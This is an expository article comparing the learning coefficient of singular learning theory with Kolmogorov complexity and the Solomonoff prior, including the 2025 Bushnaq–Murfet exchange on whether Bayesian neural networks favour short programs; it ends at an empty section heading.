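# The learning coefficient and the Solomonoff prior: two measures of simplicity for learning machines

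## Program length and the learning coefficient as measures of simplicity

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It describes an ideal predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer can express and initially gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Singular learning theory is a theory of Bayesian statistics developed since about 2000, largely by Sumio Watanabe and his collaborators. It covers neural networks and other models for which the standard theorems of statistics fail.

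Solomonoff's theory measures the complexity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that expresses it. Watanabe's theory uses the learning coefficient, which measures how much of the parameter space does almost as well as the best parameters. Some researchers hold that the learning coefficient is the measure of complexity that Solomonoff's theory only idealized. Judging that claim requires both definitions and an understanding of how each measure affects a learner's predictions.

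### Solomonoff induction

Any finite set of observations fits many hypotheses. A Bayesian learner weighs them by giving each a prior probability before seeing the data, then multiplying that prior by the probability the hypothesis gave to the data. Bayes' rule doesn't specify which hypotheses to include or how to set the priors. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces Solomonoff's answer to Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest. To follow both, Solomonoff needed a measure of simplicity that applies to any hypothesis, and he found it in the theory of computation.

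A universal machine is an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, including programs that imitate other computers. Solomonoff's theory mostly uses a version that reads its input one bit at a time, from left to right, and never erases what it has written. The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed universal machine. Rathmanner and Hutter compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random thousand-digit number. A one-line loop prints the 9s, so their complexity is low. The random number has no description much shorter than itself, so a program that prints it must contain all of its digits. Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every object. No algorithm computes K, but a search can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs.

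A hypothesis ν is a rule that assigns probabilities to sequences of observations, and its complexity K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that computes those probabilities. The universal prior gives ν the weight 2^(−K(ν)), so simpler hypotheses get more weight, and each extra bit of program halves it. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most one. Every computable hypothesis gets some weight, in keeping with Epicurus's principle of multiple explanations.

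Another method gives nearly the same predictions. If each bit of a universal machine's input is chosen by a coin toss, the probability that the output begins with a given string x is the Solomonoff distribution, written M(x). Shorter programs contribute more to M(x), even though its definition doesn't refer to simplicity. For example, if a 10-bit program and a 13-bit program both print x, then 1,024 of the possible 20-bit inputs begin with the shorter program and only 128 with the longer one, because the bits after a finished program can take any value. The shorter program therefore contributes eight times as much to M(x). This freedom to change the symbols of a program or the parameters of a model without changing the behaviour is called degeneracy, and it is the main thing the two theories have in common.

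Rathmanner and Hutter explain that M equals the average of all hypotheses under the universal prior, up to a constant factor. This agreement holds for the probabilities of strings but not for the weights of single hypotheses. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang weights each hypothesis by the chance that random code expresses it. He points out that a hypothesis can get a large weight from many long programs, with no guarantee that a short one exists. He argues that this prior has no simple relation to the one built on K, even though both lead to the same M up to a constant factor. So even among programs, having a short description is different from being easy to hit at random, which is what the learning coefficient measures.

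The case for the universal prior rests on a bound on prediction error, which *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) derives in a few steps. Here, μ denotes the process that generates the data, and ξ denotes the average of all hypotheses under the universal prior.

1. The average includes μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so ξ(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x) for every string x.
2. Taking logarithms, log₂(μ(x)/ξ(x)) ≤ K(μ), however long x is.
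3. Averaged over data from μ, the left-hand side is the sum of the expected errors at every step, so the total error is at most K(μ) bits.

The error at each step here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The inequality in the first line is called dominance, and M has the same property. For any computable predictor, M assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the predictor assigns it, so M satisfies the same bound up to a constant.

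This result is strong because it bounds the total error over an infinite future. If a 100-bit program generates a sequence with no randomness, the probabilities that ξ assigns to wrong next symbols sum to at most 100 × 0.693, or about 69, so the errors must approach zero. Hutter also shows that no other prior with a short description can improve on the bound by more than a constant.

AIXI, the ideal agent that Hutter defined, predicts with the universal prior and picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

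### Parametrized models and free energy

Because nobody can run every program, people who build learning systems start instead from a parametrized model, a family of probability distributions p(x|w) with one member for each setting of the parameters w. In a neural network, w is the list of connection weights. A prior density φ(w) represents the initial belief about the parameters. After n observations x₁, …, xₙ, the posterior density at w is proportional to φ(w) times the product of the probabilities p(xᵢ|w).

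The evidence, Zₙ, is the probability that the whole model gives to the data, averaged over the prior:

Zₙ = ∫ φ(w) p(x₁|w) ⋯ p(xₙ|w) dw

The marginal likelihood Zₙ corresponds to ξ in Solomonoff's theory, but it is an integral over parameters instead of a sum over programs. The free energy is Fₙ = −ln Zₙ, so a lower free energy means that the model as a whole predicted the data better. Free energy is measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats.

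For a long time statisticians could estimate this integral only in well-behaved cases. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and every small change of the parameters changes the predictions at a measurable rate. In such a model the posterior tightens into a bell curve around the best parameter, and the classical Laplace approximation replaces the integral by the volume under that curve. With n observations one can determine each parameter to within about 1/√n, which adds a penalty of ½ ln n nats. For a model with d parameters the total is (d/2) ln n, and the model's complexity on this account is the coefficient d/2, half the parameter count.

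Neural networks violate both conditions. In a network whose units pass on positive signals and block negative ones, doubling the weights into a unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged. If all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A model with such freedom is called singular, and a bell curve is the wrong shape for its posterior. In a 2024 interview, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet told Daniel Filan that the symmetries shared by every point of the parameter space are uninteresting. The theory is useful because different solutions have different amounts of degeneracy, and a Bayesian learner trades this off against accuracy.

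Watanabe found the formula that replaces the Laplace approximation. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, gives it as

Fₙ = n Lₙ(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a bounded term

Here Lₙ(w₀) is the average loss per observation at an optimal parameter w₀. The loss on an observation is minus the log of the probability the model gave it. Up to a small fluctuation, Lₙ(w₀) is the lowest average loss the model can reach on the data. The learning coefficient is λ, and the multiplicity m is a whole number that contributes a much smaller correction. The bounded term varies with the data but does not grow with n. In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, which gives the classical result. In a singular model with a prior that is positive at the degenerate points, λ is usually smaller than d/2, often far smaller.

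The formula requires the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters, roughly one that a power series describes near every point, and the observations to be independent draws from one source. When no parameter matches the truth exactly, Watanabe also requires a condition on how much the losses vary, and warns that the free energy can behave differently without it. The expansion is still the standard one, and *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) starts from it in the same form.

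### Computing λ from volumes

The excess loss at a parameter is its expected loss minus the lowest attainable expected loss. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters whose excess loss is below ε, as the prior measures volume. Watanabe shows that as ε shrinks towards zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to

ε^λ × (ln(1/ε))^(m − 1)

This law defines λ and m, and a rough argument shows why they also appear in the free energy. In the evidence integral, a parameter with excess loss e has about exp(−n × e) times the weight of an optimal one. Parameters with excess loss well above 1/n contribute almost nothing, so the integral is close to exp(−n Lₙ(w₀)) times V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law and taking the negative logarithm gives λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n. The complexity term is therefore the negative log probability, in nats, that a parameter drawn from the prior has excess loss of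 at most about 1/n.

Three small examples show how the calculation goes, with a prior that is uniform near the origin.

Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its excess loss is w². The loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2√ε. The volume is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. This is a regular model with d = 1.

Now suppose there are two parameters and the excess loss is w₁² + w₂². The good region is a disc of radius √ε and area πε, so λ = 1, which is again half the number of parameters.

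The excess loss w₁²w₂² arises in the smallest possible two-layer network, which multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always zero. The network's output is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the optimal parameters form two lines that cross at the origin. From any other point on these lines, one can move in one direction and its reverse without increasing the loss. At the origin one can move along either line, but moving along both at once increases the loss, so the origin is a singularity. On the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the region with excess loss below ε has area 4√ε + 2√ε ln(1/ε). For small ε the second term dominates. It contains ε to the power 1/2 and one logarithm, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. For ε = 0.0001 the area is about 0.22, about 700 times the area of the disc in the previous example, although both models have two parameters.

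In all three examples λ could be read off at the origin, but a large network has many separate regions of low loss, and it helps to have a number for each. Lau and colleagues define the local learning coefficient, or LLC, as the same exponent with the volume measured only in a small ball around a chosen local minimum of the loss. In his interview with Filan, Murfet gives an example with ten parameters in which the loss near some point is a sum of eight squares. The loss there doesn't change in the other two directions, and the LLC is 8/2 = 4. For the more complicated loss w₁²w₂⁴, Lau and colleagues obtain an LLC of 1/4. They also prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth and reversible change of coordinates near the point. For most trained networks no exact value is available, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling parameters close to the trained ones.

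Lau and colleagues interpret the LLC in terms of bits. Each halving of the error requires about λ more bits to specify a parameter in the good region. The learning coefficient λ is therefore a rate, whereas K is a length, the total number of bits needed to write down a hypothesis.

The contrast is sharper in prediction error. Watanabe shows that the expected loss on the next observation equals the increase in average free energy from n to n + 1 observations. This is the lowest attainable loss plus about λ/n, so the excess over the lowest attainable loss, summed over n observations, is roughly λ ln n nats. Solomonoff's corresponding bound is K(μ) bits, which doesn't depend on n. Watanabe's total keeps growing because a real number always has more digits to learn. With λ = 10 and a million observations, it is about 138 nats, or 199 bits.

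### How the posterior divides between two regions

The local version of the expansion tells us which of two kinds of solution a Bayesian learner will end up with. Let A and B be two regions of parameter space, each around its own local minimum. The posterior probability of a region is proportional to its share of the evidence integral, so the log odds are the difference between the two local free energies. Leaving out the multiplicities and the bounded terms,

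ln(P(A)/P(B)) = n × (loss(B) − loss(A)) + (λ(B) − λ(A)) × ln n

The loss difference is multiplied by n, while the difference in learning coefficients is multiplied only by ln n. The difference in learning coefficients therefore matters most when data are few, and any fixed advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs it, though this can take many observations. Suppose region B is more accurate than region A by 0.0001 nats per observation, but its learning coefficient is higher by 20. The log odds in favour of A, the simpler region, are then 20 ln n − 0.0001 n.

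| Observations | Log odds for the simpler region, in nats | Region with most of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +183 | A, the simpler |
| 1 million | +176 | A |
| 2.9 million | +8 | A, by about 2,000 to 1 |
| 3.1 million | −11 | B, by about 60,000 to 1 |
| 10 million | −678 | B, the more accurate |

The two solutions are equally probable at just under three million observations. Between 2.9 and 3.1 million, the learner goes from near certainty of one solution to near certainty of the other. Murfet describes such jumps as the main way learning in singular models differs from the smooth narrowing of a bell-shaped posterior.

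The terms this arithmetic leaves out do not grow like n or ln n, but they may not be small at a realistic sample size, and Murfet concedes that they could in principle hide the effect. Chance fluctuations in the measured losses can also shift the crossing point when the two regions make different predictions. Furthermore, the theory describes Bayesian updating, while engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Murfet calls the extension of the theory to that process a prediction to test, with no rigorous justification so far.

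Solomonoff's theory has a similar trade-off, but its penalty for complexity stays fixed as data come in. Under the universal prior, a hypothesis that is 20 bits longer starts with a penalty of 20 × 0.693, or about 14 nats. An accuracy advantage of 0.0001 nats per observation offsets this after roughly 140,000 observations. A learning coefficient that is higher by 20 carries a penalty that grows with the data, so the same advantage needs about twenty times as many observations to offset it.

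### Three forms of the claim

The claim that the learning coefficient is the real version of Kolmogorov complexity could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

The boldest version is that λ replaces K as the right notion of complexity. Murfet argued for it in the comments under *Proof idea: SLT to AIT*, a 2025 post by Lucius Bushnaq on the forum LessWrong. He started from the fact that the derivation of Solomonoff's bound works for any prior. If the prior gives the truth weight w, the total error is at most ln(1/w), and K enters only because Solomonoff chose to set the weights by program length. In a model with continuous parameters, the prior affects only a constant term in the error, while the leading term grows with ln n. In a singular model, the coefficient of the leading term is λ, which depends on the truth that the learner faces. Murfet saw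 no clear reason to care more about the constant than about the growing term, and he called K's central place "an artifact of the use of a countable hypothesis class". Hutter takes the opposite view of the same mathematics. He regards countable classes as large enough for every philosophical and computational purpose, and the logarithmic growth as very slow.

A different claim is that λ is what K becomes when one passes from programs to continuous models. If so, the two are not competing measures, and it should be possible to prove a link between them. Bushnaq had already tried to reduce singular learning theory to the theory of program length in *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*. In his exchange with Murfet, he considered recurrent networks, which feed their own output back in and can therefore imitate a universal machine. He expected their free energy formula to contain program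 lengths in place of λ, though only as an upper bound. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, work in the other direction, with a theorem in which λ appears in an upper bound on −ln M. The claim requires more than an inequality. Even if λ never exceeds some multiple of program length, it may be much smaller, so the order of two hypotheses by λ could be the reverse of their order by K.

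The most modest version is that λ is only an analogue of K. Lang takes roughly this position when he compares a network with random initial weights to a universal machine with random input. He calls this an interesting analogy and says it might become close if gradient descent turned out to resemble Bayesian updating. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one participant listed as a point of agreement that K and the LLC are "potentially measuring different things".

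The choice between these versions matters most for arguments that use the universal prior to draw conclusions about trained networks. If λ is what K becomes, such an argument can carry over with its numbers adjusted. If λ replaces K, or is only similar to it, someone has to redo the argument in terms of the volume of parameters, and the conclusion may change.

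## The 2025 dispute over whether networks inherit a preference for short programs

In February 2025 Lucius Bushnaq, then at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, outlined a proof that Bayesian learning in some neural networks is a form of Solomonoff induction. If the proof worked, these networks would give more weight to short programs even though nobody had built that preference into the prior. Daniel Murfet objected that K is central only when the hypotheses form a countable list. In the exchange of comments that followed, the two came close to agreeing on a weaker relation. In September Bushnaq published an error bound for networks that does not require one of the main assumptions of singular learning theory.

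### The proof sketch

In *Proof idea* Bushnaq divided the argument into six claims.

1. Solomonoff induction still works when the task is to predict labels from inputs. The learner sees a string of bits and predicts one further bit, which may also depend on hidden random bits. Its total error is at most the length of the shortest program for the process, plus the randomness that no predictor could remove.
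2. One can restrict the learner to programs of exactly N bits and make them all equally probable. If a process needs far fewer than N bits, the remaining bits are free to vary, so many programs implement it. A process that needs ten bits fewer than another has about a thousand times as many programs.
3. One can also limit running time and memory. The true process may then be out of reach, so the guarantee becomes a relative one. If some program within the limits predicts well, the learner's total error exceeds that program's error by at most the program's length in bits.
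4. Switching to another universal machine adds at most the length of a simulator for the old one, as long as the limits leave room for the simulation.
5. A recurrent network can act as such a limited machine, and so can a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) if its output goes back in as its next input. The number of weights limits the length of the program, and the number of passes limits the running time.
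6. Bayesian learning on such a network, with a uniform prior over the weights, is therefore bounded induction, meaning Solomonoff-style prediction restricted to programs below fixed limits of length, running time and memory.

The preference for short programs comes from the second claim. In the network version, a few layers simulate a universal machine and the others store the program it runs. A shorter program leaves more of the storage weights free, so a larger share of all weight settings produces the same behavior. Networks without a feedback loop cannot run such programs, and Bushnaq expected λ to correspond to circuit size for them.

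Bushnaq called the post an early-stage sketch. In December 2025 he added a note that it contained many mistakes and that later work had replaced it. He regarded the first four claims as small variations on textbook results. The third also assumes that limited computation is enough to predict the data well. One commenter pointed out that this is false of many conceivable processes. The fifth claim took the most work. Published proofs that transformers can simulate universal machines were further from what he needed than he had thought, so he built his own construction.

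Like singular learning theory, the sketch describes an exact Bayesian learner. It grew out of an earlier discussion in which Dmitry Vaintrob objected to Lucius Bushnaq that gradient descent does not sample from the Bayesian prior. His example was the parity problem, in which the label depends on whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. The rule is short, and elementary linear algebra can find it from examples, but it is hard for a network to learn by gradient descent. Bushnaq agreed and treated gradient descent as only an approximation to the Bayesian learner that takes less compute.

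### Where program length enters the error

Murfet accepted that networks can serve as a universal class of models, but in the *Proof idea* comments he objected to the sixth claim. His objection relies on the fact that the total error is at most ln(1/w) nats for any prior that gives the true process μ weight w. Program length therefore affects Solomonoff's bound only through the choice of prior weights.

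With continuous parameters no single setting has positive probability, so the learner has a prior density w(μ) instead. For a regular model with d parameters, a classical result bounds the total error over n observations by approximately

ln(1/w(μ)) + (d/2) ln(n/2π) + a sensitivity term

The sensitivity term measures how sharply the predictions respond to small parameter changes near the truth. Murfet set it aside because it hardly changes with n. One could still choose a density that falls with program length, and K(μ) would then appear in the first term, but that term stays constant while the second grows.

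A defender of K has a good answer to this objection for regular models, but Murfet argued that the answer fails for neural networks. In a regular model the coefficient d/2 is the same whatever the truth is, so the growing term cannot distinguish a simple process from a complicated one, while program length still can through the constant. In a neural network, λ replaces d/2 and depends on the process that generates the data, so both terms distinguish simple truths from complicated ones, but only the λ term grows. Murfet admitted that nobody had yet worked out the singular version of this exact bound, and he relied on Watanabe's free energy formula as a guide to its form.

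Hutter had dismissed the logarithmic growth as very slow. Murfet found this hard to reconcile with the practice of treating all of human science as the data a Solomonoff predictor conditions on, because n is then enormous.

If program length contributes K bits to the constant term, the growing term, λ log₂ n bits, equals that contribution when the number of observations n is 2^(K/λ). For example, if K is 1,000 and λ is 50, the two are equal at 2²⁰ observations, or about a million. Because λ is in the exponent, modest changes in it greatly change the number of observations required.

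| λ | Observations at which λ log₂ n reaches 1,000 bits |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 1,000 |
| 50 | about 1 million |
| 25 | about 1.1 trillion |
| 10 | about 10³⁰ |

The growing term eventually exceeds the constant term, but a learner with λ = 10 and a program length of 1,000 bits will never see enough data for that to happen. Murfet's argument is stronger when applied to future errors. The constant term adds a fixed amount to the learner's total loss, mostly early on. After a million observations, a learner with λ = 50 has an expected excess loss of about λ/n, or 0.00005 nats, on the next observation, and program length has almost no further effect.

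### Finite precision and a bound for transformers

Real networks store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so their possible settings form a finite list and the bound ln(1/w) applies. Murfet anticipated this reply in the *Proof idea* thread and called the guarantee "sort of weak sauce". The bound holds for any prior over the list, and he saw no connection to K unless someone chose the prior weights to match it. He added that the gaps between neighbouring settings affect a learner only when it has a great deal of data. Until then, the continuous theory describes the learner well, just as differential equations describe sound in a solid made of atoms.

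Bushnaq answered that nobody has to put K in by hand. If the network can simulate a universal machine, a uniform prior over the weights acts as a uniform prior over that machine's programs, which already favours short ones. He had an explicit bound for a transformer that can represent the true process exactly. In bits, it is

total error ≤ f × P + f × (4.5 + 2.5r) × K(μ) + a constant

Here f is the number of bits per weight, P is the number of weights needed to build the simulated machine, and r is the width of the network's residual stream, the channel that carries information from layer to layer. The factor in brackets reflects how wastefully his construction stores a program, and he thought it should be possible to reduce this factor to 1.

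With 16-bit weights and a width of 1,000, each bit of program length adds about 40,000 bits to this bound. For a 1,000-bit program, the middle term is about 40 million bits, while Solomonoff's bound is 1,000 bits. A predictor that always assigns each binary label a probability of one half loses one bit per label, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the network will do better than guessing until the network has seen more than 40 million labels. The bound shows that program length limits the error of such a network, but it gives no reason to think that the network's prior resembles the universal prior in detail.

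Murfet asked where n was in this formula. Bushnaq replied that it was absent because the precision was finite. If f goes to infinity, the bound becomes useless and one has to expand in n instead. Bushnaq had not carried out this expansion, but he expected ½ log n to replace f, which fits the fact that n observations determine an ordinary parameter only to within about 1/√n. Program length would then multiply log n, as λ does in the free energy formula, and Murfet's complaint that K affects only the constant term would no longer apply.

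A later theorem makes the link between program length and finite-precision networks much tighter, though for a different quantity. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied transformers that apply the same block repeatedly and store every weight at a fixed precision. A network's norm measures the total size of its weights, and engineers often penalize it during training. Musat proved that the smallest norm of any such network that computes a function f, in suitable units, approaches K(f)/log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. The logarithm appears because a weight's position carries more information than its value. For a function with a complexity of about a million bits, the formula gives about 52,000 nonzero weights of the smallest allowed size, and the position of each encodes roughly 20 bits.

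This theorem is about the single smallest network, while Bushnaq's argument depends on the share of all weight settings that compute a function. Musat distinguishes the two and reports from preliminary work that the full posterior under common priors is unlikely to match the posterior under the universal prior. One reason to expect a difference is that a weight that has to be zero adds nothing to the norm, but under a uniform prior, fixing a weight at zero takes as many bits as fixing it at any other value.

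### Program length as an upper limit on λ

The exchange in the *Proof idea* comments ended close to agreement. In Murfet's restatement of Bushnaq's argument, programs correspond to particular points in the continuous space of weights. If a program leaves some of the storage unused, changing the corresponding weights doesn't affect the output, and this degeneracy lowers the LLC at that point. The LLC is therefore at most the length of the program, and taking the shortest program that reproduces the data gives λ ≤ K. Murfet and two co-authors had proved an inequality of this kind in 2021 for Turing machines whose code may contain errors.

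Bushnaq accepted most of this, with two corrections. The bound needs an extra term for the weights that simulate the machine, and K needs a constant factor, which he expected to be at least ½. He also conceded that describing λ as "sort of" Kolmogorov complexity had been somewhat misleading. He now compared the two measures to program lengths in two different programming languages. Any program in one language can be run in the other through a simulator, but the shortest equivalent program usually doesn't use the simulator. Similarly, a network may have an easier way to predict well than running a program on a simulated machine, in which case λ would be lower than the bound.

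Bushnaq and Murfet disagreed about the LLC at a point that does encode a program. Bushnaq had hoped it would be close to the length of the code. Murfet said this would surprise him, since a program that corrects its own errors can have an LLC below the number of bits it uses. Bushnaq allowed that Murfet might be right, because a real-valued weight can hold any number of bits in its digits. He had expected to exploit this, but found it harder than he had thought to use less than one effective parameter per bit.

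An extreme case shows how much the two measures could differ. Suppose a network reads a 1,000-bit program from the digits of one weight, and all the other weights are free. If the loss rises quadratically around the correct value, this weight contributes only ½ to λ, however long the program is. The 1,000 bits still affect the learner's error. The digits can matter only if tiny changes to the weight alter the predictions, so the range of acceptable values is narrower by a factor of about 2^1,000. That adds about 1,000 bits to the part of the free energy that does not grow with n. In this network, program length is in the constant term, as Murfet said, even though the prior is uniform rather than chosen to match K.

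Murfet also derived a relation in the other direction from the rule that each halving of the excess loss takes about λ more bits. With an LLC of 50, reducing the excess loss by a factor of 2²⁰ takes about 1,000 bits. This limits only the number of bits needed to refine a rough solution. The rough solution has its own description length, which λ does not measure.

### Whether Solomonoff's theory justifies Occam's razor

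Even if a network's prior exactly matched the universal prior, we would need a further reason to think it predicts well. Many writers find that reason in Solomonoff's error bound, which they take to prove that simpler hypotheses are more likely to lead to the truth. Sterkenburg (2016) argues in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* that the bound does not prove this. Murfet cited this paper when he distinguished the general Bayesian bound from the choice of weights.

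Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument as follows. Solomonoff's predictors give more probability to data that a universal machine can compress, so they favour simplicity. They also converge to the true probabilities in essentially every case. A preference for simplicity is therefore reliable. Convergence "in essentially every case" tacitly assumes that the source of the data is effective, meaning that an algorithm can approximate its probabilities from below.

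A theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter makes the assumption explicit. It shows that feeding random bits to universal machines produces exactly the same class of predictors, Solomonoff's, as averaging over all effective sources with an effective prior. Sterkenburg uses this result to restate the argument. The first premise becomes that these predictors assume an effective source, and the second that they are reliable if the source is effective. A Bayesian learner with any other countable class of hypotheses is reliable in the same sense if the truth is in its class, so the restated argument no longer connects reliability with simplicity.

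The universal prior guarantees eventual success and also keeps the total error below K(μ) bits, so it learns simple processes quickly. But any prior quickly learns the processes to which it gives large weights. The universal prior's speed is an advantage only if the processes one meets tend to have short programs, which is an assumption about the world that does not follow from the bound.

In the later chapter *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) attributes the predictor's reliability to dominance, which doesn't depend on describing the predictor in terms of program length. One can generate the same class of predictors from input bits that are not fair coin tosses, and the direct link between a shorter program and a higher probability then disappears.

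The chapter also includes the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence by computing the predictor's probabilities at each step and choosing as the next bit one to which it gave at most ½. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it. Bounded induction is computable, so it fails on some computable sequence and lacks the universal reliability that made Solomonoff's predictor attractive. Sterkenburg adds that any computable method counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction if one picks a suitable machine and suitable limits. He concludes that it's more useful to study the particular bias of a learning method than to call it a stand-in for the universal prior.

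This criticism applies only partly to Bushnaq's programme, because Bushnaq fixes an architecture and tries to prove a numerical bound for it. The point about justification still applies to both the programme and the learning coefficient. A Bayesian network learns faster when the best solution has a low λ, but that is no reason to expect that solutions with low λ can describe the world.

### A bound that allows the data to change

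Watanabe's theory assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source. Solomonoff's bound does not need this assumption, and in *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq (2025) set out to prove a bound for networks that does not need it either. His example is a classifier that learns from pictures of animals outdoors and then has to label animals indoors. A theory that assumes a single source of pictures does not apply once the source changes.

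The learner starts with a uniform prior over a box of possible weights. It predicts a binary label for each input and updates after seeing the actual label. By Bayes' rule, the product of the probabilities it gave to the n observed labels equals the average, over the box, of the probability that each network gives to all n labels. The proof gives a lower bound on this average.

1. Choose any reference network w* and any tolerance ε. Collect the networks whose log-probabilities, in bits, differ from those of w* by at most ε for every possible input and for both labels.
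2. Write the share of the box that these networks occupy as 2^(−C). The cost C is the number of bits needed to locate the behaviour of w* in the space of weights.
3. Each of these networks gives the n labels at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives them. Leaving out all the other networks can only lower the average, so the learner gives the labels at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives them.
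4. Taking logarithms, the learner's total loss is at most the total loss of w* plus C + nε bits.

The argument has the same form as the dominance argument for the universal prior, with 2^(−C) in place of 2^(−K(μ)). No step depends on where the inputs come from. If C is 1,000 bits at a tolerance of 0.0001 bits per label, then over a million labels the learner's total loss exceeds the reference network's by at most 1,100 bits, with 1,000 from C and 100 from the tolerance. A smaller tolerance reduces the second term but increases C, so one can choose the tolerance that gives the tightest bound.

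The bound measures the learner against w*, so it is of little use if no network in the box can label both outdoor and indoor pictures well. It also limits only the total loss. If w* is always right and nearly certain, the learner can give the correct label a probability below one half at most about 1,100 times, because it loses more than one bit each time. All of these mistakes could come after the pictures move indoors, before enough indoor labels arrive to correct the learner. A network whose weights stay fixed after training receives no such corrections, and the bound does not cover its later mistakes.

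Singular learning theory instead estimates the expected excess loss on the next example, which is much more precise than a limit on the total. With λ = 50 and a million training examples, the estimate is about 0.00005 nats. It holds only if the next example comes from the same source as the training data.

### Two ways to measure the good region

The cost C and the learning coefficient are both defined using the volume of a set of good parameters. Bushnaq compares the two definitions, which differ in several respects.

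| | Volume that defines λ | Volume in Bushnaq's bound |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | the process that generated the labels | a reference network |
| Inputs | weighted by their frequency in training | every possible input |
| Requirement | average divergence below ε | largest difference in log-probability at most ε |
| Choice of ε | shrinks like 1/n | free |

The choice of inputs matters most. Suppose some weights in the animal classifier affect its answers only for indoor pictures. If the training data contains only outdoor pictures, those weights can change without affecting the answers on that data, so they add nothing to λ. They still add to C, because networks that match w* must also give the same answers as w* on indoor pictures. Two solutions can therefore have the same λ on the training data but very different values of C once the inputs change. Leaving out inputs that are certain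 never to occur, such as pictures above some level of brightness, can make C smaller.

Bushnaq suggests that C would presumably be smaller than −log₂ V(ε), the corresponding quantity in singular learning theory, but his own reasoning implies that C is larger. If w* predicts the true process exactly, a network that stays within ε of w* on every input also has an average divergence of at most ε on the training inputs. Bushnaq's set is therefore contained in the set whose volume is V(ε), and its smaller volume makes C larger.

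Requiring a match in the worst case makes a difference even when there is only one input. Suppose a model with a single parameter w gives the label 1 a probability of ½ + w, and the true value of w is 0. At a tolerance of 0.01 bits, the average divergence allows w to be as far as 0.059 from zero, while the log-probability condition allows only 0.0035. If the tolerance shrinks by a factor of 100, the first range shrinks by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. The first volume therefore scales with exponent ½, which is the learning coefficient of this model, and the second with exponent 1. In a regular model like this one, Bushnaq's complexity term grows about twice as fast with n as the one in singular learning theory, even before accounting for any change in the data.

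Bushnaq asks whether C also grows in proportion to log(1/ε) in real networks, with its own coefficient, and whether the sampling methods that researchers use to estimate λ could estimate that coefficient. Estimating it looks difficult, because a sample of inputs can show the average discrepancy between two networks but may miss the input on which they differ most.

### Two conjectures about networks and programs

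The September bound applies to any model with parameters, so it doesn't show that networks favour short programs. Bushnaq stated two conjectures that would connect networks to short programs, one for each direction.

Under the first conjecture, a learner that averages over programs predicts almost as well as any given network. Its extra loss is at most the network's complexity C, plus the length of a program that describes the architecture, plus a small allowance per observation for limited precision. Under the second, a learner that averages over networks predicts almost as well as any given program within the limits. Its extra loss is at most the length of that program, plus a term for building a universal machine inside the network, plus a similar allowance. If both were true, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than switching programming languages.

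Bushnaq expected something like the first conjecture to hold, because a universal machine with enough time and memory can simulate any network to any precision. Arguments that apply conclusions about the universal prior to networks rely on the second conjecture. If it fails, a network could give a short program far less weight than the universal prior does, or none.

He thought the second conjecture was false in general. His definition of a network covers any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and he doubted that a uniform prior over polynomials behaves much like one over programs. The natural fix is to consider only architectures that can simulate a universal machine, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps. Bushnaq had at first believed that this condition would be enough, but he tried and failed to prove the conjecture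 for transformers.

The program length appears with no factor in front of it only if the weights that a short program leaves unused can take any value without disturbing the computation. In the construction behind his earlier bound, Bushnaq switched off unused neurons with large negative biases, which are constants added to a neuron's input. Such a neuron stays off only while its incoming weights are small enough, so those weights are not completely free. In his attempts for transformers, a factor above 1 kept appearing in front of the program length.

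Such a factor is more serious than the fixed number of bits that changing programming languages can add to a program's length. With a factor of 2, a program that is 100 bits longer than another may lose 200 bits of guaranteed weight instead of 100, and the gap widens as programs get longer. In September 2025 Bushnaq did not know whether a cleverer way to simulate the machine would remove the factor, or whether the architecture needs another property he had not identified.

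## Turing machines whose code may contain errors

Murfet's earlier inequality of the form λ ≤ K comes from a simpler setting, where the parameters are the code of a program and no network has to simulate it. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) studies how a Bayesian learner finds a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. It allows every symbol of the code to be uncertain, which turns a discrete set of programs into a continuous space with a learning coefficient. In this setting λ depends on a program's length and on how it works, including whether it can recover from errors in reading its own code.

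### From a program to a smooth loss

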